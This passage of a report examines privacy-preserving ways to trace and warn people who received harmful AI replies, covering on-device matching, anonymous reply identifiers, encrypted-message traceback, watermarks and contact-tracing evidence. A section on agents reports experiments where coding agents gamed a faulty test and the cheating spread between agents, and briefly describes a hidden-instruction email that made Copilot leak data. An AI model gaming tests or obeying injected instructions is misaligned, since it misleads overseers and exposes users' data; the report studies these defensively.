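The figures also describe what users wrote, so they don't show how many people received a harmful reply. OpenAI reported that the latest GPT-5 gave the desired response in about 91% of its suicide-related tests. Multiplying the other 9% by 1.2 million wouldn't give the number of harmful replies a week, because test conversations may be harder than real ones, an undesired response isn't necessarily dangerous, and one person may receive several replies.

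Counts like these can show that a problem is large enough to justify withdrawing a model or starting a search. The provider can't use them to warn anyone, because the methods discard the link between a conversation and an account, and restoring it would remove the privacy protection. If a count suggested that 20,000 people had received the bad drug advice, the provider would have to run a second search of the original logs, keeping the account numbers, to warn them.

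## Matching on the user's own device

A provider has to link a harmful reply to an account only because it sends the warning itself. DP-3T avoided that step by publishing patients' codes and letting each phone check for matches. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent for harmful AI replies, so the two designs below were assembled for this report from parts that exist in other systems. In Design A, the provider publishes a description of the harmful output, and each device looks for it among its saved replies. In Design B, every reply has its own random number, and the provider publishes the numbers of the harmful ones.

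### Design A: publishing a description

In the drug example, Design A would work like this:

1. Engineers confirm the fault and write descriptions of the bad advice. They need quite a few, say 50, because the model worded its answer differently each time.
2. The provider publishes the list with a digital signature, so that nobody else can raise an alarm.
3. Each device downloads the list and compares every description with every reply it has saved.
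4. If one matches, the device warns its owner. The provider doesn't find out.

The closest precedent concerns false rumours on WhatsApp, which encrypts messages so that the company can't read them. *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?* (Reis, Melo and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the app carry a list of fingerprints of images that fact-checkers had already debunked. The phone would fingerprint each image before sending it and after receiving it, and show a warning if the fingerprint was on the list. These fingerprints change little when someone crops an image or adds a few words to it.

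To see whether such a list would arrive in time, the researchers collected images from public political groups around the 2018 election in Brazil and the 2019 election in India. Of the shares of debunked images, 40.7% in Brazil and 82.2% in India came after the debunking. The Indian figure falls to 71.7% without the most shared image. *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (2021) extends the idea to text and estimates that matching on the phone could identify up to 40% of misinformation shares in public WhatsApp groups. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022), a review of such measures, calls the approach technically feasible.

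A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so its replies are harder to match than a forwarded image, which stays nearly the same from phone to phone. A device would need embeddings or a small language model to recognise the bad advice, and either will sometimes flag a harmless reply.

### How many false alerts

Suppose that each user has 1,000 saved replies and that the device wrongly reports a match once in every million comparisons. Then

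expected false matches per user = 50 × 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.05

A few users would get more than one false alert, so about 4.9% would get at least one. Among 100 million users, that is about 4.9 million people. At most 20,000 people received the bad advice, so only about one alert in 250 would be right.

To keep false alerts down to 20,000, about one for each correct alert, the error rate would have to be

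20,000 ÷ (100,000,000 × 50,000) = 4 per billion comparisons

Apple's August 2021 plan to scan people's photos for known child sexual abuse images gives some idea of what false-match rate is achievable. According to Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, Apple measured three false matches per 100 million and assumed one per million as a precaution. Even the measured rate is more than seven times the highest that Design A can tolerate, and Apple was matching copies of known images, which is easier than matching paraphrases. Open Privacy points out that outsiders knew almost nothing about the roughly 100 million photos in Apple's test.

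| Replies compared | False matches per comparison | Users with a false alert |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 1 per million | 4.9 million |
| All 1,000 | 30 per billion, as Apple measured for photos | 150,000 |
| All 1,000 | 4 per billion | 20,000 |
| About 10, from the 48 hours of the fault | 1 per million | 50,000 |
| About 10, from the 48 hours of the fault | 30 per billion | 1,500 |

Apple dealt with errors by requiring 30 matches before anyone looked at an account. It chose that threshold to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. This solution won't work for Design A, because a person who got the bad drug advice probably got it only once.

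The last two rows of the table show a better one. The average user in the example had two conversations during the 48 hours. If each contained five replies, the device would have only ten to check. Checking so few depends on knowing when the fault began and ended, and limiting the check to those dates would help much less if the fault lasted six months.

The calculation also treats every reply as equally likely to trigger a false alert. But a device could first search for the names of both drugs, as the provider's own search would, and ignore replies that don't name both. The remaining false alerts would go mostly to people who had asked about those two drugs and received a correct answer. This error would be mild, because the alert would only repeat a warning they had already read.

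However, no person can check a match before the owner sees it. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* raised this problem about a related Apple feature, which was to recognise pornography using software on the phone. It argued that nobody had built a filter that reliably told pornography from medical images or fine art, and that such judgements usually need a human. In Design A, adding a human reviewer would mean sending the reply to the provider, which the design is meant to avoid.

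Design A protects privacy only if the provider gives up its own copy of the conversations. Most chat histories are now stored on the provider's servers, and if they stayed there, users would be as exposed as before and would also have a scanner on their phones. But a provider without a copy couldn't count the harmful replies, and would have to learn about faults from complaints and its own tests.

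### Design B: numbering every reply

Design B keeps the text on the server and moves the link to the person onto the device.

1. The user's device starts a conversation by showing that its owner is a paying or registered customer, without showing which one.
2. The service attaches a reply identifier, a random number 16 bytes long, to each reply. The server stores it with the text, the time and the model version, but no account. The device stores it too.
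3. When a fault comes to light, the provider searches the text on its server, and reviewers check the doubtful cases.
4. The provider publishes the identifiers of the harmful replies.
5. Every device downloads the list and checks whether it holds any of those identifiers.

For the drug example, the list would take up 320 kB (20,000 × 16 bytes), less than a typical photo. Matching is exact. With about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible identifiers, the chance of a single accidental match with the list would be about 6 in 10²⁴, even if 100 million users held 1,000 identifiers each.

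The errors in Design B come from the search on the server. Half of the flagged conversations might be harmless even after filtering, so publishing them all unchecked could produce as many false alerts as correct ones. But reviewers can remove the harmless ones before publication, without seeing an account name.

Design B reveals less to other users than the Bluetooth apps do. Anna's phone broadcast its codes to everyone on the train, so a curious passenger could later find them on the public list. A reply identifier is stored only on one person's devices and the provider's server, so other users learn nothing from seeing it on the list. Uptake also matters less, because only the recipient's device has to take part. If 60% of recipients still have their identifiers, 60% can get a warning.

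The device has to download the whole list. If it sent its identifiers to the server to be checked, the server could see that they all belonged to one person, and it has the text of every reply. Cho and colleagues analysed the same weakness in contact tracing. They showed that mixing in random fake codes doesn't help, because the server can identify the real ones. They suggested splitting each request among several independent servers that would mix different users' codes together. That isn't necessary here, because the list is only 320 kB and each device can download all of it.

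One refinement would be to publish a hash of each identifier instead of the identifier itself. The device could still check the list by hashing its own identifiers. A person who later wanted to see the stored reply, or use it to claim compensation, could present the original identifier, which nobody could have copied from the list.

A thousand identifiers take up only 16 kB, so a device could keep them after its owner had deleted an embarrassing chat. The owner could still get a warning, but it would have to make sense without the reply, which the device would no longer have.

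### What Design B costs

The text may still identify its author. Pham and colleagues linked some nameless chats to known users. They tested almost exactly the situation Design B would create, in which everyone switches to an anonymous mode at the same moment and the provider still has their earlier chats. The attack did worse when the earlier chats were older, but still did much better than guessing. A provider that adopted Design B should therefore delete its old chats or at least separate them from accounts.

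Removing the account also makes it much harder for a provider to detect abuse, because an attacker's repeated attempts would look like questions from different people. The provider could still refuse each attempt and limit how many conversations an account may start in a day, but it couldn't ban the attacker or send help to a user who seemed to be in danger. These losses are serious for a general chatbot and probably smaller for a pharmacy's question-and-answer service.

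The third drawback is that people lose their phones, clear their browsers and delete apps. If 30% of the recipients lost their identifiers before the list came out, at most 14,000 of the 20,000 would get a warning, and the provider would have no other way to reach the rest. An encrypted backup would help if the user held the key.

European law may add paperwork. *Deploying Decentralized, Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2022) reports that legal experts classed patients' published keys as pseudonymous personal data under the GDPR, even though the keys revealed nothing about anyone's identity or movements. This classification slowed the exchange of keys between countries. Reply identifiers would probably be classed the same way, since the provider can look up the text behind each one.

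### Paying without saying who you are

Design B must charge customers without recording which conversations are theirs, and blind signatures make this possible. The usual comparison is with a clerk who stamps a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The stamp marks the slip inside, but the clerk never sees what is written on the slip.

The most common version uses RSA, a system in which anyone can check a signature but only the holder of a secret number can make one. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, but in this small example the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the secret number is 7. All results are remainders after division by 33.

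1. The phone picks a random token, 5, and a random disguise, 2. It calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and sends the 7 to the provider from the customer's account.
2. The provider checks that the customer has paid and signs by raising 7 to its secret power. 7⁷ leaves 28.
3. The phone removes the disguise by dividing 28 by 2, which gives 14. This is a valid signature on 5.
4. Later, without logging in, the phone presents 5 and 14. The provider checks that 14³ = 2,744 leaves 5, and starts the conversation.

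The provider saw 7 and 28 the first time and 5 and 14 the second. Because it doesn't know the disguise, it can't connect the two.

Mao, Liao and Liu (2024) designed a payment system for AI services on this principle. For subscriptions, they use partially blind signatures, which let the provider see an agreed part of the token, such as when the subscription ends. Subscribers can make unlimited requests until then. The visible part has to be the same for many people, because an end time exact to the second might identify the subscriber.

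Tokens hide the account but not the internet address the request comes from, so the device must also send requests through a relay run by someone other than the provider. Neither measure hides when a person writes or how much. If the provider writes the app that makes the tokens, users also have to trust that the provider hasn't built in a hidden mark.

### Services that can't read the conversation

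Apple, Google and Meta already run AI services that separate a request from the person who made it. These services use confidential computing, which runs a program in an isolated part of a server, called an enclave, that even the server's administrators can't look into. The hardware signs a statement identifying the software in the enclave, and the user's device sends nothing unless the statement shows an approved version.

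Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the system that handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts the request so that only approved servers can read it, attaches a single-use token based on RSA blind signatures, and sends it through another company's relay. The server deletes everything after replying, and Apple left out general-purpose logging. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple has since worked with Google and NVIDIA to run the system in Google's data centres as well, under the same rules.

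Google's Private AI Compute supports Pixel phone features such as summaries of recordings. It also uses outside relays and anonymous tokens, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). Meta built a similar system for WhatsApp and used it in May 2026 to launch Incognito Chat, a private mode for its chatbot.

The three systems show that the anonymous half of Design B is practical on a large scale. But they discard the text as soon as they have replied, so there is nothing on the server to search. That leaves Design A, which works only if the device keeps the replies. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) promised users an in-app log of their requests and the data they shared, which could be a starting point. Incognito Chat's messages, by contrast, disappear by default, and Quartz (2026) reports that closing the app or locking the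 phone ends the session.

Mark Zuckerberg called Incognito Chat the first major AI product with "no log of your conversations stored on servers". In a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, the security researcher Alan Woodward agreed that people's questions to an AI should stay private, but warned that users were "placing a great deal of trust in the AI not to lead users astray". If a reply contributed to someone's death, neither the family nor Meta could retrieve the reply. Neither design could reach the next person who got the same advice in an incognito chat, so a public notice would be the only way to warn them.

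Confidential computing also has limits. The security firm NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's system, and *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. The reviewers found strong protection against a rogue employee, but none against Google as a whole deciding to expose users' data, because Google designs the chips and controls the program that approves the software. They also found that timing might reveal who sent a request in some circumstances. Google replied that the number of simultaneous users makes this difficult.

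The obvious alternative is to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Anderson and colleagues explain that existing methods work for simple tasks such as digital signatures, but that running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

Enclaves can leak, and Meta acknowledges that researchers have repeatedly got around the guarantees enclaves offer. *OTRO* (2026) examines one weak point, the tokenizer, which splits a prompt into pieces for the model. The tokenizer looks up each piece at a memory address that stays the same while the server runs, so someone who could watch which addresses it used might work out parts of the prompt.

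An enclave could conceivably avoid some of Design B's drawbacks. It could store the text with the accounts and run only searches whose code the provider had published in advance. Employees would never see the accounts, but the enclave could still link an attacker's requests to one another. Such a system would break Apple's rule that no data remains after the reply, and users would have to trust the hardware for months instead of seconds.

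### A public list that doesn't name its customers

Software companies have long warned customers in a way that resembles both designs. Public databases list known flaws by product and version, and each organisation checks the list against its own software inventory, without having to send the database any information. When researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool, in December 2021, organisations around the world searched their own systems for the affected versions. Many struggled because Log4j was built into other products and nobody had listed it.

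The comparison favours Design B because a reply identifier, like a version number, is either on the list or not, whereas a description leaves room for argument. It also shows how much matching depends on the inventory. A person who has no record of their replies can't check them against the list, just as a company that doesn't know it runs Log4j can't tell that a warning about Log4j applies to it.

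Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, so researchers usually give the software's maker time to prepare a fix first. The problem is worse for harmful AI outputs, because a provider can't patch a reply that somebody has already read.

### Spreading the harm

The bad drug advice is fairly safe to describe, because the description can include a note that the advice is wrong. But if a chatbot had given out a working recipe for a poison, a list that described the recipe well enough to match it would also help people looking for one, and they would learn from the list that the model had produced it.

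The provider could publish fingerprints instead of descriptions. *BinaryShield* (2025) proposes a method for AI services that want to share information about attacks without sharing the underlying text. It turns a text into a string of ones and zeros that is similar for similar texts, then flips some of them at random. The chance of keeping each digit is

p = e^α ÷ (e^α + 1)

where α sets the balance between privacy and accuracy. At α = 3, about 5% of the digits flip, so two similar texts still look alike. At α = 0, half of them flip, and the fingerprint is useless. The noise makes it harder to work backwards to the text, but it can't prevent guessing. A fingerprint that lets a phone recognise a harmful reply also lets anyone else test whether a text of their own is close to it.

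Private set intersection could hide the fingerprints altogether. It lets two parties find the items they have in common without showing each other the rest. In one simple version, the phone turns each saved reply x into a number h(x), and the server turns each harmful reply y into h(y). The phone also has a secret number a, and the server has a secret number b.

1. The phone sends h(x)ᵃ for each saved reply.
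2. The server raises each of these to the power b and returns them, along with h(y)ᵇ for each harmful reply.
3. The phone raises the server's numbers to the power a and looks for equal results.

If x and y are the same, then (h(x)ᵃ)ᵇ = (h(y)ᵇ)ᵃ, and the phone finds a match. The calculations use remainders, as in the signature example, so neither side can feasibly undo the other's secret power. The phone learns which of its replies are harmful, and the server learns only how many replies the phone has.

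This method needs x and y to be identical, so it would miss the same advice worded differently. More elaborate versions tolerate small differences but need more resources. With 100 million users and 1,000 replies each, the server would also have to process 100 billion numbers, whereas a public list only has to be downloaded. Design B doesn't need this method, because its list of random numbers reveals nothing about the content.

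### Who decides what the phone looks for?

Hiding the list also prevents outsiders from checking what is on it. This was central to the dispute over Apple's 2021 plan to have phones compare photos bound for iCloud with a concealed list of known abuse images. According to ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism*, 30 matches would have led to a review by Apple's staff and, if they confirmed the matches, a report to the authorities. Security researchers, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others feared that governments could use the system for mass surveillance, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021). If someone changed the list, the phone could look for other images, such as protest posters. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

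Unlike in Apple's plan, anyone can read Design A's list, and only the phone's owner learns about a match. The owner also has good reason to want the match to succeed, whereas Apple's system was designed to find evidence against the owner. But an app update could change who receives the result, and the part that is hard to build, software that searches everyone's private conversations for a given meaning, would already be in place.

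Even well-meaning designers find further uses for such software. Reis and colleagues stressed that their WhatsApp proposal protected privacy because all matching took place on the phone. But they also suggested features that aren't needed to warn anyone. Facebook could optionally count matches and collect statistics about users who repeatedly send debunked content, and the app could block people from forwarding a matched image.

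A public list brings a smaller risk of forged matches, in which someone constructs a harmless text that matches an entry on the list. Educated Guesswork explains that Apple's defence relied on a second, secret fingerprint and on human review, neither of which is available when the phone does all the checking against a public list. In Design A, a forged match would cause an unnecessary warning, which is annoying but doesn't put anyone under suspicion.

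Troncoso and colleagues say that their system can do nothing except notify contacts. The device's part of Design B comes close to this. It compares random numbers, so no change to the list could make it look for a photo, a message or an opinion. The server's part has no such limit, because the provider can search the stored text for anything. If the provider published the identifiers of replies about abortion, the phones would find them, and a small change to the app would let it report who had them.

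In the Google/Apple system, the company that made the phone's software was separate from the health authority that ran the server. That arrangement had drawbacks. Troncoso and colleagues report that limits in the first version delayed some countries' warnings by up to eight hours, and that iPhone 6 owners had to wait six months for support. An AI provider could build Design B into its own app more quickly because it wouldn't have to ask Apple or Google for anything. But the same company would then write the app, hold the text and choose the list, and users would have to trust its assurance that it kept these three roles separate.

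## Following an output past its first recipient

Searching the provider's log, or publishing a list for users' devices to check, finds only direct recipients, some of whom will have passed the output on. Contact tracers can follow an infection from person to person by interviewing each contact in turn. An AI output is harder to trace because it moves between companies and devices that keep different records, and whoever holds the next record may not know the output was faulty.

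| Route | Who holds the next record | What linking it to the provider's log would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Private message | The two people's phones; the messaging company knows who wrote to whom and when | Who confides in whom, and about what |
| Public post | The website, if it records visits | Who reads about which subjects |
| A business's app | The business | Who its customers are, and what they asked |
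| Another AI agent | Whoever runs that agent | What its user asked for, and any data it handled |

A public post is the easiest to deal with, because a correction underneath it reaches later readers without identifying anyone. Private messages are the most sensitive. *User Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Untraceability in Messaging Platforms* (2025) points out that knowing someone contacted a journalist or a health support group can reveal their circumstances, even if nobody reads the messages.

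### Businesses that build on a model

Suppose the faulty model also answers questions in a pharmacy's app. The provider may have the bad advice in its log but not the customers' names, and the pharmacy knows its customers but has no reason to suspect the replies. They can warn the customers without pooling their records:

1. The provider looks up which business accounts used the faulty version. It doesn't need any text for this.
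2. It searches the replies it still has and sends each business the request numbers of the harmful ones. If it has already deleted them, it sends the dates and a description, and the business searches its own copies.
3. The pharmacy matches the request numbers to its customers and warns them.
4. It tells the provider how many people it found and how many it reached.

If the app gave the bad advice 900 times, the pharmacy might match 850 of the request numbers to 800 customers. The provider would learn how many customers were matched, but not their names. The pharmacy would learn which of its customers received bad advice, but it already knew who they were. If the provider instead collected the names itself, it would hold a single list of customers from pharmacies, fertility clinics and divorce lawyers.

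Investigators sometimes need records sent in the other direction. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers, and the companies that deploy their agents, make logs available to incident investigators on request. That is reasonable for finding the cause of a fault, but for warning people, it is better for the provider to send request numbers to the businesses than to collect their customers' names.

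The chain may be longer if the pharmacy bought its app from a software company that supplies 300 pharmacies, because the provider may know only the software company. Each company then passes the request numbers to the next, much as in a product recall. If the software company ignores the provider's message, customers of all 300 pharmacies miss the warning.

A business's app may have translated or shortened the model's reply, in which case only the business knows what the customer read. Jenkins and colleagues describe agents assembled from a model, plugins and search tools that belong to different contributors, so the person supervising an agent may find that another company controls the logs. A business may also prefer not to tell customers that its app gave them dangerous advice, and a provider without the customers' names can't easily check whether the business told them.

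Jenkins and colleagues want researchers to work out when the duties to monitor, compensate and put things right should pass from one company to another. A provider could settle part of this question now by writing contracts that require businesses to store request numbers, name an emergency contact and let an outside auditor check the count.

### Tracing messages in an encrypted chat

The company running WhatsApp or a similar encrypted service can see who messaged whom, but not whether a message was forwarded. *Traceback for End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (Tyagi, Miers and Ristenpart, 2019) describes a way to recover that information after a recipient reports a message.

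Suppose Rosa pastes the bad drug advice, m, into a message to her brother Ivo, and Ivo forwards it to Lena.

1. Rosa's phone sends Ivo a random tracing key, k₁, inside the encrypted message. The platform stores a fingerprint of the message, F(k₁, m), and an encrypted key, k₀, that leads nowhere.
2. When Ivo forwards the message, his phone sends Lena a new key, k₂. The platform stores F(k₂, m), along with k₁ encrypted under k₂.
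3. Lena reports the message and hands over k₂. The platform calculates F(k₂, m), finds the matching entry and decrypts k₁.
4. With k₁ it finds Rosa's entry and decrypts k₀. No entry matches F(k₀, m), so the message started with Rosa.

The platform stores the encrypted entries and users hold the keys, so neither can read the entries until someone reports a message. A report unlocks only the entries in that message's chain.

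This version, path traceback, is of little use for warning people. It leads back to Rosa, whom the AI provider could have found in its own log, and it misses the six cousins she also sent the advice to. Tyagi and colleagues list notifying past recipients as one purpose of tracing, and they designed a second version, tree traceback, for that purpose. Its entries also point forwards, so one report reveals everyone who received the message through forwarding, and who sent it to whom.

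The method needs little storage or computing time. The platform stores less than 100 bytes per message, or about 2 TB a month for a service that carries a billion messages a day, and it could keep only recent entries. Tracing takes less than 100 microseconds per message, so a tree of 20,000 messages would take under two seconds. But the platform has to store an entry for every message, because it can't know in advance which ones someone will report.

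The drug advice would also produce many separate trees. If 5,000 of the 20,000 direct recipients pasted their reply into a chat, there would be at least 5,000 trees, and a recipient in each would have to report the message.

The cryptographer Matthew Green objected to such schemes in *thinking about traceability* (2021). He argued that people may want to hide that they sent a message even when it is so widespread that its content is no longer secret. His example is a joke about the king in a fictional, tyrannical Sweden. Path traceback would give the police the name of everyone who forwarded the joke on its way to them, which he called "a recipe for persecuting innocent people". He also criticised academics for building the means of surveillance and leaving the prevention of abuse to later papers. Tyagi and colleagues had left abuse prevention to future work, though they suggested requiring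 several reports, or a decision that the content was harmful, before allowing a trace.

Later designs reveal less. Peale, Eskandarian and Boneh, in *Secure Complaint-Enabled Source-Tracking for Encrypted Messaging*, proposed identifying only the source. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Abuse Resistant Traceability with Minimal Trust for Encrypted Messaging Systems*, add three conditions for tracing a message. Several recipients must report it, it must be on an outside regulator's blocklist, and a separate moderator must approve the trace. The system resists abuse as long as one participant is honest, even if all the others collude.

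These designs improve privacy by hiding everyone except the source. That suits a platform that wants to suspend whoever started a rumour, but a warning has to reach the people the designs hide. It would need the same list of recipients that Green feared giving to the police. But a phone that checked its own forwarded messages against a public list, as in Design A, could warn its owner without anyone holding a list of recipients.

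### India's traceability rule

Rule 4(2) of India's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* requires large messaging services to be able to identify the "first originator" of a message. Only a court or an authorised government body can order a trace, and only for certain serious offences, such as threats to state security or child sexual abuse. They can't order one if a less intrusive method would work. The service doesn't have to disclose the content of any message or any information about other users.

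WhatsApp sued the Indian government over the rule and said it was like having to keep "a fingerprint of every single message sent" (IAPP, *WhatsApp sues Indian government over IT rules*). Its lawyer told the Delhi High Court in 2024 that no other country had such a rule (Udayavani, *Delhi HC adjourns hearing on Facebook, WhatsApp pleas challenging IT rules*, 2024). The case was still pending in August 2026 (Naregal, *Can India Force WhatsApp To Break End-To-End Encryption?*, 2026).

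The Internet Society's *Traceability in End-to-End Encrypted Environments* (2024) examines two methods the government has proposed. In one, each message carries its originator's identity in encrypted form, and the service holds the key. The Internet Society warns that criminals could use modified apps to attach an innocent person's identity to a message, and that thieves would want the key.

In the other method, the service keeps a library of message fingerprints. If a fingerprint depends on who sent the message to whom, it changes with every forward, and a search finds only the last step. If it depends only on the text, anyone with access to the library can find everyone who sent a given sentence, whether it was the drug advice or a protest slogan.

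Even if the rule worked perfectly, it wouldn't help warn anyone. It identifies the first sender, who in this case is a victim of the fault, and doesn't require the service to identify the people she told. It could also make her look like the author of the advice. The same could happen in Tyagi and colleagues' system to someone who copies and pastes a message instead of pressing "forward", because copying breaks the forwarding chain and makes them the message's new source.

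### Watermarks and provenance data

A watermark is a hidden pattern that shows that a text or image came from an AI system. One kind of text watermark uses a secret key to divide possible words into two groups at each step and makes the model choose slightly more often from one group. A detector with the key counts how many words came from that group.

Suppose ordinary text uses favoured words half the time and watermarked text uses them 70% of the time. A 200-word passage would then contain about 100 favoured words if it were ordinary and 140 if it were watermarked, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But "Yes, it is safe to take these two medicines together" has only ten words. A watermarked version would contain about seven favoured words, and about one in six ordinary ten-word sentences would contain at least seven by chance. The detector therefore works badly on short pieces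 of advice, which are the easiest to pass on.

A watermark or provenance data (a label attached to a file that records which tool made it) could connect a dangerous text on a forum to a particular model, so that people would know which company to tell. However, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn in *International AI Safety Report* that fairly simple changes can remove, forge or degrade these signals. Neither method can list a text's readers, because the mark or label travels with the text and sends nothing back when somebody reads it.

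A provider could also give each conversation its own mark. A 28-bit number could distinguish 200 million conversations. But if a woman used a chatbot to draft an anonymous post about her violent husband, anyone with the key and the provider's records could identify her. Jenkins and colleagues include "watermarking sessions" among the measures that may amount to surveillance. Marking each conversation would take away a lot of privacy for little benefit to tracing, because the mark would lead back to a direct recipient, whom the provider can already look for in its own log.

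A visible code would be less intrusive. When a user copies text, the app could add Design B's reply identifier, which isn't linked to an account. Someone who received the advice from a friend could then check the code against the public list of harmful replies. But many people would delete the code before sending the message, and it would be lost if someone read the advice aloud.

### Spread between AI agents

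An AI agent can pass a harmful output to another agent without a person reading it. The best evidence that agents affect each other this way comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which broke their instructions.

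When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Over five rounds, every agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. That comparison alone doesn't prove that the neighbours caused the cheating, but Vaid's experiments that changed only what the record showed are strong evidence that they did.

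In an experiment that checked for copying, the cheating agents all wrote original code, so a search for copied text would have missed them. An investigator would need to know what each agent had read. Cheats could also do harm after they were caught. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. The list of exposed agents therefore has to include those that saw a cheat marked as rejected.

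The third result is more encouraging because it suggests that ending the affected conversations might stop much of the spread without anyone reading a log. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

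Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. Models also differed, with Claude Opus 5.5 reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments show that agents can pass on bad behaviour, but nobody has measured how often they pass on dangerous advice that reaches a person.

Tracing the spread of a harmful output could expose a lot of personal data, because agents' logs contain their users' instructions, files and browsing history. Ezell and colleagues describe an attack in which an email with hidden instructions made Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal sensitive information without the user's knowledge. To find out where else that email went, an investigator might have to search other people's inboxes. In a network like Vaid's, up to 6 + 30 + 150 = 186 agents are within three steps of the first cheater. If they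 all worked for different people, an investigator who read all their logs could see personal data from up to 186 users. It would be better to ask each agent's operator whether the agent had opened a particular file between certain dates, which requires only a yes or no answer.

### How the trail thins out

To reach someone at the end of a chain, a tracer needs a usable record at each step. If each step leaves one half the time, regardless of the others, the share of third-step recipients that tracing can reach is

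0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

For contact-tracing apps, coverage is roughly uptake squared. Here the number of multiplications depends on the length of the chain.

| Chance of a usable record at each step | Direct recipients reached | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |

In real chains, some steps have better records than others. If a provider has 90% of its records, a pharmacy can match half of its replies to customers, and one customer in ten forwards the advice in a traceable way, the share traced at the third step is 4.5%. Better records at the first step make it possible to reach more people at every later step. Raising the first step from 50% to 90% while the other two stay at 50% would increase the share traced at the third step from 12.5% to 22.5%.

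The value of tracing further also depends on how many people each recipient tells. At a rate of 50%, each step finds more people than the one before only if recipients tell more than two others on average. If every two recipients tell one other person on average, 20,000 direct recipients lead to 10,000 people at the second step and 5,000 at the third. Tracing would reach 10,000 of the first group, 2,500 of the second and 625 of the third. A provider might reasonably stop after the second step, because each further step means searching more records to find fewer people.

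The calculation assumes that records go missing independently, but often they don't. If a software company has deleted its records, none of the pharmacies below it can be reached. But someone who heard the advice from two people has two chances of being found.

### Where there is no trail

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, and Bengio and colleagues note that the original developer then has no oversight of how people use it. If the model gives dangerous advice, the developer has no interaction log and can't identify even the direct recipients. The site that distributed the model may have a record of who downloaded it, but not of what they asked or who else used their copy. The developer can only publish a notice and hope that people see it.

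Screenshots leave at most a partial trail, because they lose any watermark that depends on digital text and sending one starts a new chain. According to Green, however, some messaging services store a single copy of a forwarded attachment and send each recipient a pointer to it, which lets the company see which accounts opened it. A screenshot could be easier to trace on such a service than the words it shows. Green thinks private services should avoid this design.

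Speech leaves no record except in people's memories. If a daughter reads a chatbot's answer to her father over the phone, the only way to find him is to ask her, as a manual contact tracer would. She can also warn him herself, without giving his name to anyone. Green describes similar cooperative tracing, in which each person voluntarily says who sent them a message. He thinks it usually doesn't work for the police because people refuse to help or have deleted the message. People are presumably less likely to refuse to warn their own father, but a daughter who has forgotten the conversation can't warn him.

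## Warning the people who were exposed

Finding the people who received a harmful output is useful only if a warning changes what some of them do. The best evidence comes from contact-tracing apps, because researchers could compare notifications with later infections. There is much less evidence on notices about online content, and nobody appears to have measured what happens when a company warns people about an AI reply.

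### Did the apps prevent infections?

England and Wales launched the NHS COVID-19 app, which used the Google/Apple system, in September 2020. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) estimated its effect up to the end of December. About 16.5 million people, 28% of the population, used the app regularly, and it sent about 1.7 million notifications. Around 6% of the people it notified later reported a positive test, compared with 6.9% of close contacts found by manual tracers, so the app was about as good as manual tracing at picking out infected people.

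The researchers estimated the number of averted cases in two ways. A model based on the notifications gave 284,000, with a plausible range of 108,000 to 450,000. Its weakest input was how well people quarantined. In one set of UK surveys only 11% of people in quarantine said they had followed the rules properly, while another survey found that more than 80% had. The model assumed that quarantine prevented 61% of transmissions.

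The other method compared neighbouring districts that had similar case numbers before the launch. Districts with more app users went on to have fewer cases, which implied that the app had averted 594,000 cases (317,000 to 914,000), while 1.9 million actually occurred. App users may also be more careful in other ways. The matching removed much of this bias, but some may remain. Wymant and colleagues thought the true effect was probably between the two estimates.

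Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, report that new settings introduced on 29 October 2020 made the app send 2.9 times as many notifications per patient, and that its estimated effect rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. Changing the settings doesn't make users more careful, so the rise supports the case that the notifications themselves prevented infections, although a national lockdown began a week later.

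Kendall and colleagues estimated that, over the app's first year, 7 million notifications averted about 1 million cases (450,000 to 1.4 million) and 9,600 deaths (4,600 to 13,000). That is roughly one case for every seven notifications and one death for every 730. They used only the modelling method, because people were travelling too much for the comparison between districts to work. The app's privacy protections left them with only anonymous totals and little information on whether people followed the advice. They also couldn't tell when one user had entered positive tests on several days.

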